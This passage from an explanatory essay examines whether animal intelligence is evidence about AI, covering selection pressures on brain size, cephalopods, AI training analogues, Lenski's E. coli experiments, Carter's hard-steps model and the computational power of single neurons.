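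González-Forero reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) in a model by changing only the mix of challenges, how quickly the benefits of further learning diminish, and how partners' skills combine. Human-sized brains evolved only when individuals faced many challenges alone and kept benefiting from further learning. Accumulated culture might provide those continuing benefits, because skilled adults can keep learning from others, but the model does not represent culture directly. Cooperation worked against large brains because individuals could rely on their partners' brains. Competition set off arms races, but human-sized brains consumed too much energy for the arms races to settle at that size.

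The model also gave a less expected result: nothing in it selects for brain size as such. With only two traits, the logic is

change in brain size = V × S_b + C × S_f

where S_b is the direct selection on brain size, S_f is the direct selection on follicle number, V is the heritable variation in brain size, and C is how far the two traits vary together. If S_b is zero, brains still grow as long as C and S_f are positive. In González-Forero's model a difficult environment and continued learning make C positive, because of how brain and follicles develop together, and selection for fertility then pulls brain size up with it.

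The model can show that a set of causes would be enough, but not that they were the actual causes. Its results are also sensitive to its settings, and changing a single parameter can make the evolved brain shrink drastically. It also covers hominins, not crows. But it exposes a gap in the convergence argument, which infers that selection favoured a trait because the trait evolved repeatedly. Selection may have favoured something else that happened to develop alongside the trait, and the two need not be connected in a machine.

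### Cephalopods

Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid are a problem for most of these explanations. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, in *Grow Smart and Die Young*, set their lives beside those of the usual clever vertebrates:

| | Corvids | Cetaceans | Apes | Cephalopods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term bonds | With a mate | With several individuals | With several individuals | None |
| Extracting hidden food | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
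| Danger from predators | Limited | Limited | Limited | High |
| Parental care of offspring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lifespan | Over 15 years | Over 40 years | Over 40 years | 6 months to 2 years |

Yet octopuses open jars, and veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells that they later use as shelters. Amodio and colleagues caution that simple learning might explain some of this. For example, an octopus may carry shells because they once saved it from a predator, not because it plans ahead.

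In their own explanation, the ancestors of these animals lost their outer shell or enclosed it inside the body about 275 million years ago. They could then move into many new habitats, but they were easier to eat. Heavy predation favoured early breeding and short lives, as well as camouflage, quick decisions and clever foraging. Nautiluses, which kept the outer shell, live for up to 20 years.

Predation can't be the whole cause either. Several groups of sea slugs also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they defended themselves with poisons and other means that take little thought, and never evolved large brains. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, so they could respond differently. Mollo and colleagues argue that intelligence must have come before shell loss, since a soft, defenceless and stupid animal would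 have died out. Schnell, Ostojic and Fiorito reply in *Shell Loss in Cephalopods* that intelligence could have grown gradually as the dangers did.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, July 2026) is the best comparative test so far. The team went through 3,933 papers for data on the 79 species with comparable brain measurements. Species that live on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains than species of open water. This effect was about two-thirds as strong as that of body size. If anything, species that live in groups had smaller brains, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The team had complete data only on habitat, depth and whether a species is social, so they could not separate the effect of the seafloor's food from that of its predators or hiding places.

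No selection pressure in Amodio and colleagues' table is strong in all four groups. A single-cause explanation must therefore omit either the cephalopods or the whales and dolphins, or define the cause more broadly. One broader definition is "dealing with other agents", which includes predators and prey as well as companions. That applies to every group in the table, but also to sea slugs and nearly every other animal with predators.

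### Counterparts in the making of AI

Step 3 of the convergence argument requires that AI systems meet the conditions that produced intelligence in animals. Whether they do depends on which evolutionary pressure selected for intelligence.

Models face no predators during training. The closest equivalent is adversarial testing, in which people try to trick a model into misbehaving and then retrain it on its failures. Because the model survives every failure and learns from it, adversarial testing does not require it to be cautious before its first encounter. Predation favours such caution because an animal that is eaten cannot learn from the experience.

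*Scarce food.* Foraging is partly a search problem, much like the one a model faces when it learns to fix software by trial and error. The forager and the model must both find rare successes among many possible actions. Hunger has no good counterpart, because a forager lives on what it finds, whereas a model gets electricity whether or not it succeeds.

Multi-agent training, in which several systems learn by competing or cooperating, comes closest to the selection pressure animals face from rivals. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained simulated hiders and seekers against each other, rewarding only hiding and finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. Language models, however, get most of their abilities from predicting text and solving set tasks, not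 from competing with one another.

Developers train models towards answers that people prefer, which puts some pressure on models to please. But the people who rate answers usually judge one reply or one conversation at a time, whereas the social brain hypothesis is about lasting relationships, in which a cheated partner remembers and retaliates. Kinship has even less of a counterpart in training. Two copies of a model are more alike than any siblings, but training does not reward one for helping the other unless the developers choose a task that rewards this.

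A long childhood has a surprisingly close parallel in AI training. A company funds the pretraining of a huge network long before the network can earn anything, much as parents provide for their offspring while its brain grows. But parental care mostly removed a limit on brain size, so the parallel helps explain how AI systems can be so large but gives little idea of what they will be like.

Market competition has no close equivalent in the animal list. It acts on companies and on their choice of which models to keep, and it favours whatever customers will pay for. That may well include intelligence, but the evidence for this comes from customers rather than from studies of animals.

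Step 3 fails for most current training if lasting social relationships were the main cause of animal intelligence, and partly holds if difficult foraging was. Biologists have not settled the cause, so step 2 is also uncertain, and nobody can say with confidence which conditions an AI system would have to meet. AI may still have a given trait, but the animals are no longer evidence that it will.

### Whether different pressures reward the same skill

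A defender of the convergence argument can also cite cephalopods in its favor. If apes became intelligent in groups and octopuses became intelligent alone, the exact pressure can't matter very much. Several kinds of difficulty would then lead to flexible problem-solving, and training on difficult tasks could be another.

Studies of primates give this some support. Lefebvre describes how Reader and colleagues analyzed five abilities: innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food. Primates that scored high on one tended to score high on the rest, and the social abilities did not separate from the technical ones. Group size, range of foods and share of fruit in the diet formed a separate cluster. If one general ability underlies all five, selection pressure on any of them could raise the others.

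Basava and colleagues set out to test a model with three assumptions: larger brains need more resources, they can hold more useful knowledge, and useful knowledge helps an animal survive or reproduce. The model predicts that large brains evolve wherever the benefits of knowledge justify the resources, whether the animal learns from others or by itself. All three assumptions translate easily to AI, since larger networks need more resources, can hold more knowledge, and usually make fewer errors. But stated this generally, the model predicts only that networks will grow and hold more knowledge as long as the benefits are large enough, which few people doubt.

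There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the idea of a general ability. Lefebvre notes that a single common factor usually accounts for only about 40% of the variation in mammals' scores on a set of mental tests. Primates also inherited much of their brain structure from common ancestors, so abilities that rise together in primates need not do so in other lineages, let alone in machines. Strong pressure can also produce a very narrow skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, an opponent that always improved as fast as it did, and became better than any human at the game without learning to do anything else. The appeal to a general ability is more convincing for language models, which train on a great variety of problems.

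Even then it applies to abilities, not motives. Solving problems is useful under almost any selection pressure, but attachment to companions is useful only to animals that live with others. Like apes, octopuses can get food out of a closed jar, but they show no sign of the lasting bonds that apes form.

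## Replayed evolution and timing models: was intelligence inevitable?

Even if biologists agreed on which pressures selected for intelligence, they could still disagree about how reliably those pressures produce it. Intelligence might evolve almost wherever it is useful, or only after a series of lucky accidents.

### Gould, Conway Morris and Powell

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his book *Wonderful Life* (1989) that human evolution was an accident. He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". He used the term "contingency" for the way evolutionary outcomes depend on the details of history.

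Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould sometimes imagined restarting evolution from exactly the same conditions and sometimes from slightly different ones. The first experiment would show whether chance, such as which mutations occur, is enough to change the course of evolution, and the second would show whether small early changes have large later effects.

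Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, replied that evolution keeps arriving at the same solutions because few others work. In *Evolution* (2010) he extends this argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two very old groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved rotating tails for swimming, and both include species that adapted independently to very hot or very salty water.

Nature has examples for both sides. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both live on grubs that they dig out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye hooks them out with a long, thin finger. In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) agree with Gould that a replay of evolution would not produce humans, but they expect it to produce the same functions. Image-forming vision, for example, has evolved at least ten times.

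The philosopher Russell Powell argues in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) that the significance of a trait's repeated evolution depends on why it happens. Lineages may converge because physics or the problem allows few solutions, in which case we should expect the same trait on other planets. Or they may converge because they inherited the same genes and ways of developing, which make one outcome easy to reach. These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. If that inheritance was a fluke, a replay without it might produce no eyes.

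The convergence argument can therefore extend to AI only for some traits. A trait that recurs because any solver of a certain problem needs it might also appear in a machine that faces that problem. But if a trait recurs because animals inherited the same developmental machinery, its recurrence gives no reason to expect it in a machine.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment, but the biologist Richard Lenski had already started a small version of it. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day his group moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh broth with a little glucose. Every 500 generations they froze samples that they could later revive.

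The populations mostly evolved in the same direction. All twelve came to grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor. Many of the helpful mutations were in the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA.

The exception involved citrate. The broth contained about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, a leftover from a 1950 recipe meant for a different kind of experiment. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because the gene for the protein that brings citrate into the cell is switched off. Around generation 31,500, a cell in one population acquired a second copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. By generation 33,000, its descendants could use all the citrate, and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

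The cell might have evolved citrate use through an extremely rare mutation that could have struck any population at any time, or through a more ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier ones. Blount, Lenski and a colleague tested this by restarting the population from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its history. If the mutation were simply rare, old samples should have been as likely to evolve citrate use as recent ones. But citrate use evolved again only in samples from generation 20,000 or later. The team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, according to the abstract of their 2008 paper, reprinted in Khan's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* (2008).

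Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the key genetic change into strains from different times to test whether it would have helped. It gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest effect they could measure, and the strain in which it arose about 2%. But it harmed 11 of the 23 other strains they tested, five of them by more than 20%. They infer that the change was slightly useful at first but lost out to mutations that improved growth on glucose much more. Later it became harmful in many strains. It could succeed only in a strain where it was useful again, and only after competition from other mutations had weakened.

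### Faster evolution under direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, doubted that history had much to do with the delay. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as its only food, or with citrate and just enough glucose or glycerol for a few generations. They moved the cells to fresh broth once a week or not at all, which gave any citrate users days to multiply after the other food ran out. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some of which took the first steps toward using citrate within 12 generations. Lenski's ancestral strain evolved citrate use in 63 days, in broth like his. The mutations were of the same kind as in his experiment, so Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long wait was an artifact of his conditions.

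Minnich and Hovde (2025) later defended this view in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, adding that Lenski's strain has a defective gene and therefore needed an extra mutation to use citrate fully. They estimate that the necessary changes would occur together about once in 10¹⁴ cells, roughly the number they say the experiment had produced by generation 33,000. But later samples had an advantage in the replays, which they should not have had if the bacteria had only been waiting for a rare combination of changes.

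Part of the dispute is about what "contingent" means. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) notes that biologists call an event contingent either because it is unlikely or because it depends on earlier events. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use is likely to evolve when selection for it is strong. Their result doesn't settle whether it depended on earlier mutations in Lenski's flasks, where that selection was weak. It makes little sense to ask how likely citrate use is in general, because the answer depends on the strain, the environment and the time available.

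### What bacteria can show about minds

Bacteria have no neurons, and the ones that evolved to grow on citrate needed only a few mutations to make use of genes they already had. Complex brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and involved many genes, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how likely intelligence was to evolve.

Identical populations under identical pressure can evolve differently, and stronger selection can shorten the wait for a trait from 15 years to a few weeks. This matters for AI because developers reward problem-solving directly, while evolution favored it only when it led to more offspring. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. So if intelligence took a long time to evolve, that is only weak evidence that it would take long to train.

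Other experiments suggest that selection can greatly reduce the differences left by separate histories. In one that Blount and colleagues describe, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations and grew them on maltose, a different sugar. The populations varied greatly in how well they grew at first, but were much more alike after 1,000 generations on maltose. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such laboratory studies, along with comparisons of species in nature, and concluded that closely related lineages often evolve in similar ways, while lineages that have been apart for longer are more likely to evolve differently.

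If that trend continued beyond living things, we would expect trained networks, which share no ancestors with animals, to turn out very differently. But this is a long extrapolation, and language models are an imperfect test of it because they learn from human text.

### Carter's hard steps

The history of life on Earth has run only once, but its timing also provides some evidence about whether intelligence was inevitable. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of roughly 10 billion years. He saw no reason why evolution should take anywhere near the lifetime of a star to produce intelligent observers.

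If evolution usually took much less time to produce intelligent observers than a star lasts, Carter reasoned, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an unexplained coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer, intelligent observers never appear on most planets, and on the few where they do, they appear before the star dies, often late in the time available. Carter concluded that we are on one of those few planets.

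He proposed that a small number of hard steps cause the delay. A step is hard if its average waiting time is long compared with the whole period in which the planet is habitable, T. Such a step is about equally likely to happen at any moment, and the chance of completing n of them in order by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete all n steps within T, the share that have done so by time t is therefore

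F(t) = (t/T)ⁿ

On average the last step then comes at nT/(n + 1), which leaves

T − nT/(n + 1) = T/(n + 1)

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another billion or so, so T is about 5.5 billion years. With four hard steps, the expected time left is 5.5/5 = 1.1 billion years, close to what Earth seems to have. One step would leave 2.75 billion years on average, and ten would leave half a billion.

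These are averages, so they don't determine the number of steps exactly. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Seven hard steps are therefore quite possible, but hundreds are not. Carter allowed only one or two because he assumed Earth would remain habitable until the Sun left its stable phase, about 5 billion years from now.

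Hanson used a lock-picking example to show that we can't infer how hard each step was from how long it took. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter of an hour on average, because anyone who takes much longer runs out of time. Even if a lock normally took a million years to pick, those who succeeded would still have opened it in about a quarter of an hour. Similarly, even if the step from ape to human took only a few million years, it may have been extremely unlikely.

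### An alternative without hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) tests the model against the geological record. It uses the five events that earlier authors had most often proposed as hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by only a factor of two or three, much as Carter's model predicts.

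But researchers consider these events improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues suggest other explanations for this. Some lineages may have made the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Or the first lineage to make it may have taken the available space and kept others from following. It may also have destroyed the conditions that made the step possible. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, and life could probably not begin again in such an atmosphere.

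Mills and colleagues also offer a different explanation of the timing. People can't live permanently where oxygen is below roughly 53–59% of its present level, and the atmosphere has reliably exceeded that only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. If earlier steps also had to wait for suitable conditions, each could have evolved quickly once it became possible, and humans would have arrived late because the planet changed slowly.

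They don't claim to have refuted Carter. Their account also needs the environmental changes to have been likely. If the rise of oxygen was itself a fluke, there would still be a hard step, though a geological one. But Carter had rejected fast evolution because he could think of no reason for a long delay, so their account weakens his conclusion considerably.

### What our own existence hides

The hard-steps model relies on an observation selection effect, which arises when we could not have made an observation unless a certain condition held. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that asks about its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. We therefore can't work out which is true just from the fact that humans evolved.

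Shulman and Bostrom use convergent evolution to get around this problem. Our ancestors had to take every step that led to us, or we would not exist. But our existence didn't depend on octopuses or crows becoming clever too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. From that starting point, evolution produced complex learning, memory and tool use both in our lineage and outside it. That would be surprising if those abilities were extremely hard to evolve.

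However, convergence is evidence only about the steps up to roughly the level of a crow or an octopus. No other living species has reached human level independently, so we have no such evidence about the later steps. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from that level, it may be a hard further step, or the common ancestor may have been lucky enough to have a kind of nervous system that later evolution could easily extend.

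That last possibility is a problem for the convergence argument as well as for estimates of difficulty. The neurons that all clever animals share may have been hard to evolve. These animals also evolved on the same planet and were affected by the same chance events. If large brains in both birds and mammals could evolve only after the asteroid that killed most dinosaurs, then crows and elephants are clever partly because of the same piece of luck.

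The first species to evolve human-level intelligence may stop others from doing so by taking over the planet. If so, we would be the only species with it whether the step was easy or hard, and its absence in other animals wouldn't show that it was hard to evolve.

All this depends on the Self-Sampling Assumption, that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of a suitable kind. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, under which our existence favours theories with many observers like us. If we started out thinking that easy and hard intelligence were equally likely, adding this assumption would make easy intelligence about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, almost regardless of what biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence, and philosophers have not settled which approach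 is right.

### Evolving a mind and building one

Whether evolution was bound to produce intelligence doesn't settle whether people can build it. If the step from ape to human was a one-in-a-trillion fluke, engineers wouldn't need to repeat it, because they can study brains and train models on human writing. Engineers might still fail even if evolution produces intelligence on every planet with animals, since the search could take more attempts than they could run.

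Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's search directly. They assumed a simulation of a billion years of evolution, with about 10²⁵ neurons in all the world's animals at any one time. To finish in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. They concluded that even a century of steady improvement in computers would not provide enough computing power, although a more efficient search might need many orders of magnitude less.

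Instead of closing that gap, AI developers trained networks by gradient descent, largely on human text. The resulting systems now match or exceed human experts at many intellectual tasks. Writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec once pointed to animals as proof that engineers could build intelligent machines, much as birds had shown that flight was possible. Today's systems settle that part of the debate without any appeal to animals.

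AI's success does not show that intelligence was likely to evolve, because an intelligent species designed the training and supplied the text. It also does not show that artificial minds resemble animal ones.

### Artificial systems as a test of contingency

AI may also help to answer Gould's question. When every clever animal shares a feature, biologists can't easily tell whether intelligence requires it or the animals merely inherited it. In *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022), Solé and Seoane suggest studying "synthetic minds" (engineered networks and robots that evolve) as an alternative to comparing species. These systems should repeatedly evolve designs already seen in nature if mathematics and physics allow few options, but they could be very unlike any animal if many designs are possible.

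Solé and Seoane favour strong constraints and give several examples. One is the visual system, where early stages pick out edges and later ones combine them into shapes and objects. Artificial networks that learn to recognise objects also process images in stages, and the activity of some of their units correlates with that of neurons in the human visual system. This may be because edges are among the simplest and most informative features of natural images, so any system that learns from such images would benefit from detecting them.

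Some of their examples are stronger evidence than others. They also cite the threshold unit, which becomes active when its combined input is large enough, as something brains and artificial networks share. But Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based their artificial neuron on real ones in the 1940s, so this similarity was copied. Early designers also borrowed the idea of processing images in stages from the brain. What the units in each stage learn to detect is better evidence, because nobody specified it. Genes in living cells are a stronger example of a constraint on threshold units, because they switch one another on and off through similar threshold responses, although the molecules involved are quite different.

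A similarity between a network and a brain therefore supports Conway Morris's side only if nobody designed it into the network and the network did not learn it from human data. Differences are often easier to interpret. If a system can do a task without a feature that every clever animal has, the task doesn't require that feature. A language model can write a working computer program, although none of its predecessors had to find food or escape from a predator. Programming therefore doesn't require a system that natural selection shaped for survival, even though natural selection did shape the people who wrote the model's training examples.

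## Recordings and simulations of single neurons

All intelligent animals have living neurons, which artificial networks lack. This difference may make it hard to draw conclusions about machines from animals, or it may matter as little as the difference between feathers and aluminium does for flight.

### One kind of cell

Apes, crows and octopuses all inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, and many parts of these cells are older than that ancestor. Single-celled relatives of animals have versions of several proteins that neurons use at synapses and of neurons' ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane.

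Neurons have changed since that ancestor lived. The excitatory neurons of birds and mammals differ, and in octopuses the cell body usually sits on a stalk to one side of the signal's path. But all these neurons have branches, synapses and ion channels that work on the same principles, so the basic unit has varied much less than the wiring over the course of animal evolution.

Comb jellies, transparent sea animals, may be an exception. Some biologists think their lineage split off before any other living animal group and evolved neurons separately, partly because comb jellies lack several of the chemical messengers that other nervous systems use. Others think that neurons evolved once and that sponges, which have none, lost them. Either way, no comb jelly has a large brain, so they aren't an example of intelligence built from different units.

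The shared cell weakens the convergence argument only if neurons do something important that artificial units can't do, or can do only with a lot of computation. Researchers have tested what a single neuron can be made to compute, how large an artificial network must be to imitate one, and what neurons do in living animals. People often treat these as the same question, which makes the results look more contradictory than they are. Most of this work is on pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the mammalian cortex, so it provides little evidence about crows or octopuses.

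### How a dendrite computes

Dendrites carry signals to the cell body. They also contain voltage-sensitive ion channels, which can amplify a signal before it leaves the branch.

One important amplifier is the NMDA receptor, a channel at many excitatory synapses. When a neuron is at rest, its inside is about 70 millivolts negative relative to its outside, and a magnesium ion blocks the channel. Current flows only if the sending cell has released the chemical glutamate and the voltage on the branch has already risen enough to dislodge the magnesium. In their simulations of human and rat neurons, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, use a standard formula for this:

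share of channels free of magnesium = 1 / (1 + e^(−γV) × M/3.57)

Here V is the voltage in millivolts, M is the magnesium concentration (1 millimolar in the simulations), and γ sets how sharply the channel responds to voltage. With γ at 0.062, a common choice, about 4% of the channels are free of magnesium at −70 millivolts and about 51% at −20.

The result is a feedback loop in which current through the first active synapses raises the voltage, which frees more channels, which let in more current. If enough neighbouring synapses are active at about the same time, the voltage on that branch jumps. Neuroscientists call this jump an NMDA spike. The spike weakens as it spreads, so it can be large on one branch and barely noticeable on another. Sodium and calcium channels can also produce local spikes.

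In one simulated human neuron, the combined response to inputs on a single branch was smaller than the sum of the individual responses until about 35 synapses were active, and larger after that. The position of the inputs therefore matters. Forty active synapses on that branch would trigger the feedback that amplifies the response, but forty spread evenly over eight similar branches would not.

Suppose that inputs A and B arrive on one branch and C and D on another, that a branch spikes only if both its inputs are active, and that one branch spike is enough to make the cell fire. The cell then fires for A with B and for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. No single artificial unit with a threshold θ can do the same. The weights of A and B would have to total more than θ, as would those of C and D, so all four would total more than 2θ. But the weights of A and C would have to total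 at most θ, as would those of B and D, so all four would total at most 2θ.

Three units in two layers, one for each branch and one for the cell body, can do it easily. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* reports that the neuroscientist Bartlett Mel and several colleagues found that dendrites have thresholds distinct from that of the whole cell. Yiota Poirazi and others realised that a neuron might therefore work like a network with several layers.

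The number of branches that can act separately depends on the cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews a simulation in which a human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for the corresponding rat neuron.

### What one cell can be made to compute

A classic test is "exclusive or" (XOR), which requires a response to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. An ordinary artificial unit fails because it adds its inputs, so if each one alone is enough to activate it, both together will activate it too.

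In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from the cell bodies and upper dendrites of human cortical neurons, in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. According to Shapira and colleagues, Gidon's team found a new type of calcium spike in the dendrites. The spike was largest when the input just reached the threshold, and it shrank as the input grew stronger. When the team put this response into a computer model of the cell, the model's dendrite spiked for either of two groups of inputs, but not for both at once.

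The recordings established the unusual response, and the model showed that this response could produce XOR. XOR is also easy to build from artificial units. A single unit can compute it if its function f rises and then falls, and three ordinary units can compute it together.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) trains a simulated rat neuron on much harder tasks, using a method called TwinProp. An artificial network first learns to copy the simulated cell's behaviour to the millisecond. Gradient descent through this copy then determines how to change the strengths and positions of the cell's synapses. After tuning, the cell classified images and sounds far more accurately than a simple unit could.

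The cell also solved 10-bit parity, which means telling whether a string of ten zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so no digit is informative by itself. The cell did much worse on such tasks when the researchers removed its NMDA receptors or collapsed its branches.

This is impressive for one cell, but the baselines were also single units. Eleven threshold units in two layers can solve 10-bit parity exactly. For each k from 1 to 10, one first-layer unit detects whether the input contains at least k ones. The eleventh unit alternately adds and subtracts the outputs of those ten.

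A living neuron also has no digital copy of itself from which to calculate the best changes. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, avoided this problem by deriving a learning rule from the physics of current flow in dendrites. By adjusting only its synapses, a simulated neuron that followed the rule learned computations usually associated with networks. This makes it more plausible that real neurons could learn such computations, but it doesn't show that they do.

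### How hard a cell is to imitate

David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) asked how large an artificial network had to be to reproduce a neuron's behaviour. They simulated a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex and trained networks to predict, from the same inputs, the millisecond in which it would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers. For a simulated cell without NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough.

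Aizenbud and colleagues used the same approach to compare human and rat cells. They gave every cell the same three-layer network to imitate it, and counted a cell as more complex if the network did worse. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. The complexity index is

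FCI = ½ × log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC))

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 human and 12 rat neurons from different layers of the cortex, each for 12,000 runs of ten seconds. The human cells had an average score of 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. In the scores for individual cells, released in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the lowest human score (0.31) is above the highest rat score (0.25).

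These averages convert back to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network's shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large for human cells, but for all 24 cells its AUC exceeded 0.991, the level that Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as good enough. The simulated dendrites were probably easier to imitate than real ones because, for lack of data, the models left out dendritic sodium and calcium channels, including those responsible for Gidon's XOR result.

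Steigman (2026) says in *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, a statement from the Hebrew University, that human neurons compute in more complex ways than those of other mammals, but the study compared them only with rats. Much of the difference may be due to size. The total surface area of the dendrites alone explained 74% of the variation in the study's complexity index. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a pyramidal neuron in layers 2 and 3 have a total length of about 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. Aizenbud and colleagues placed synapses at a fixed density, so the network imitating a larger cell also had more inputs to track. Differences between human and rat synapses also contributed. The gap narrowed but did not close when the team gave every cell rat synapses, and human synapses made even rat cells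 harder to imitate.

Crows and parrots pack many small neurons into a small brain. If large dendrites make a neuron complex, these neurons should be relatively simple, and the complexity of individual neurons is then unlikely to explain why ravens match apes on many tests. Confirming this would require measuring bird neurons.

Using imitation to measure complexity has a more basic problem, which is that the result depends on the model doing the imitating. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that Beniaguev's networks were large because they were badly suited to the task. Those networks had no memory, so at every step they had to reread the inputs from many past milliseconds, which takes a lot of weights. A first layer of 128 units that reads 1,278 inputs over 50 milliseconds already needs about 8 million.

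Spieler and colleagues instead designed a model, called the ELM neuron, that keeps a few running memories. At each millisecond it updates every memory roughly as follows:

new memory = e^(−1/τ) × old memory + update from the current inputs

The time constant τ sets how fast the memory fades. If τ is 25 milliseconds, 37% of a memory remains after 25 milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer calculates the update from the inputs and the existing memories. In one version, the model first adds up neighbouring inputs in groups, much as a dendritic branch would.

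The ELM neuron was tested on Beniaguev's data from the simulated rat cell. The table shows how many adjustable numbers each model needed to predict the cell's firing well enough. The last column compares that count with the 1,279 numbers in a single artificial unit that has the same 1,278 inputs.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Multiple of one artificial unit |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev's network without memory | About 10 million | About 7,800 |
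| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 | About 210 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | About 41 |
| ELM neuron with grouped inputs | 8,000 | About 6 |

The imitated cell was the same in every row, yet the multiple fell from thousands to six. Claims that a neuron is "worth" so many artificial units therefore depend partly on the network chosen for the comparison. Even the smallest figure is an upper limit, since a better design might need fewer numbers.

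However, Spieler and colleagues found that an accurate copy of the cell needed between 10 and 20 memories, many more than standard simplified neurons have. Accuracy also fell markedly when they removed the hidden layer, which lets inputs affect one another. An ordinary artificial unit has no memory and adds its inputs independently, so it can't match the cell whatever its weights.

### What dendrites do in living animals

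Researchers choose the inputs to a simulated cell, so to learn whether dendrites act separately in ordinary life, they have to record from them in a moving animal. This is difficult because, as The Transmitter explains, a pulse that starts at the cell body can also travel back into the dendrites, so activity in a dendrite may have come from the cell body.

In a *Science* paper published in July 2026, Attila Losonczy's group at UT Southwestern used very fast voltage imaging to record from the dendrites and cell bodies of place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location. The mice ran on small wheels through virtual environments and received sips of water at certain points.

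In familiar surroundings, the dendrites' activity mostly matched the cell body's, according to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of their earlier activity. In a completely new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body, which caught up only after more exploration. This early dendritic activity could hardly have been an echo of the cell body's firing.

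UT Southwestern's announcement, *Branches of neurons act as minicomputers in the brain* (2026), says dendritic branches help individual cells remember the past and anticipate the future. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the recordings show only that dendrites can hold different information from the cell body, not what calculation they perform with it. Dendrites may also be less independent elsewhere. In CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, most fast dendritic spikes in navigating mice follow a pulse from the cell body.

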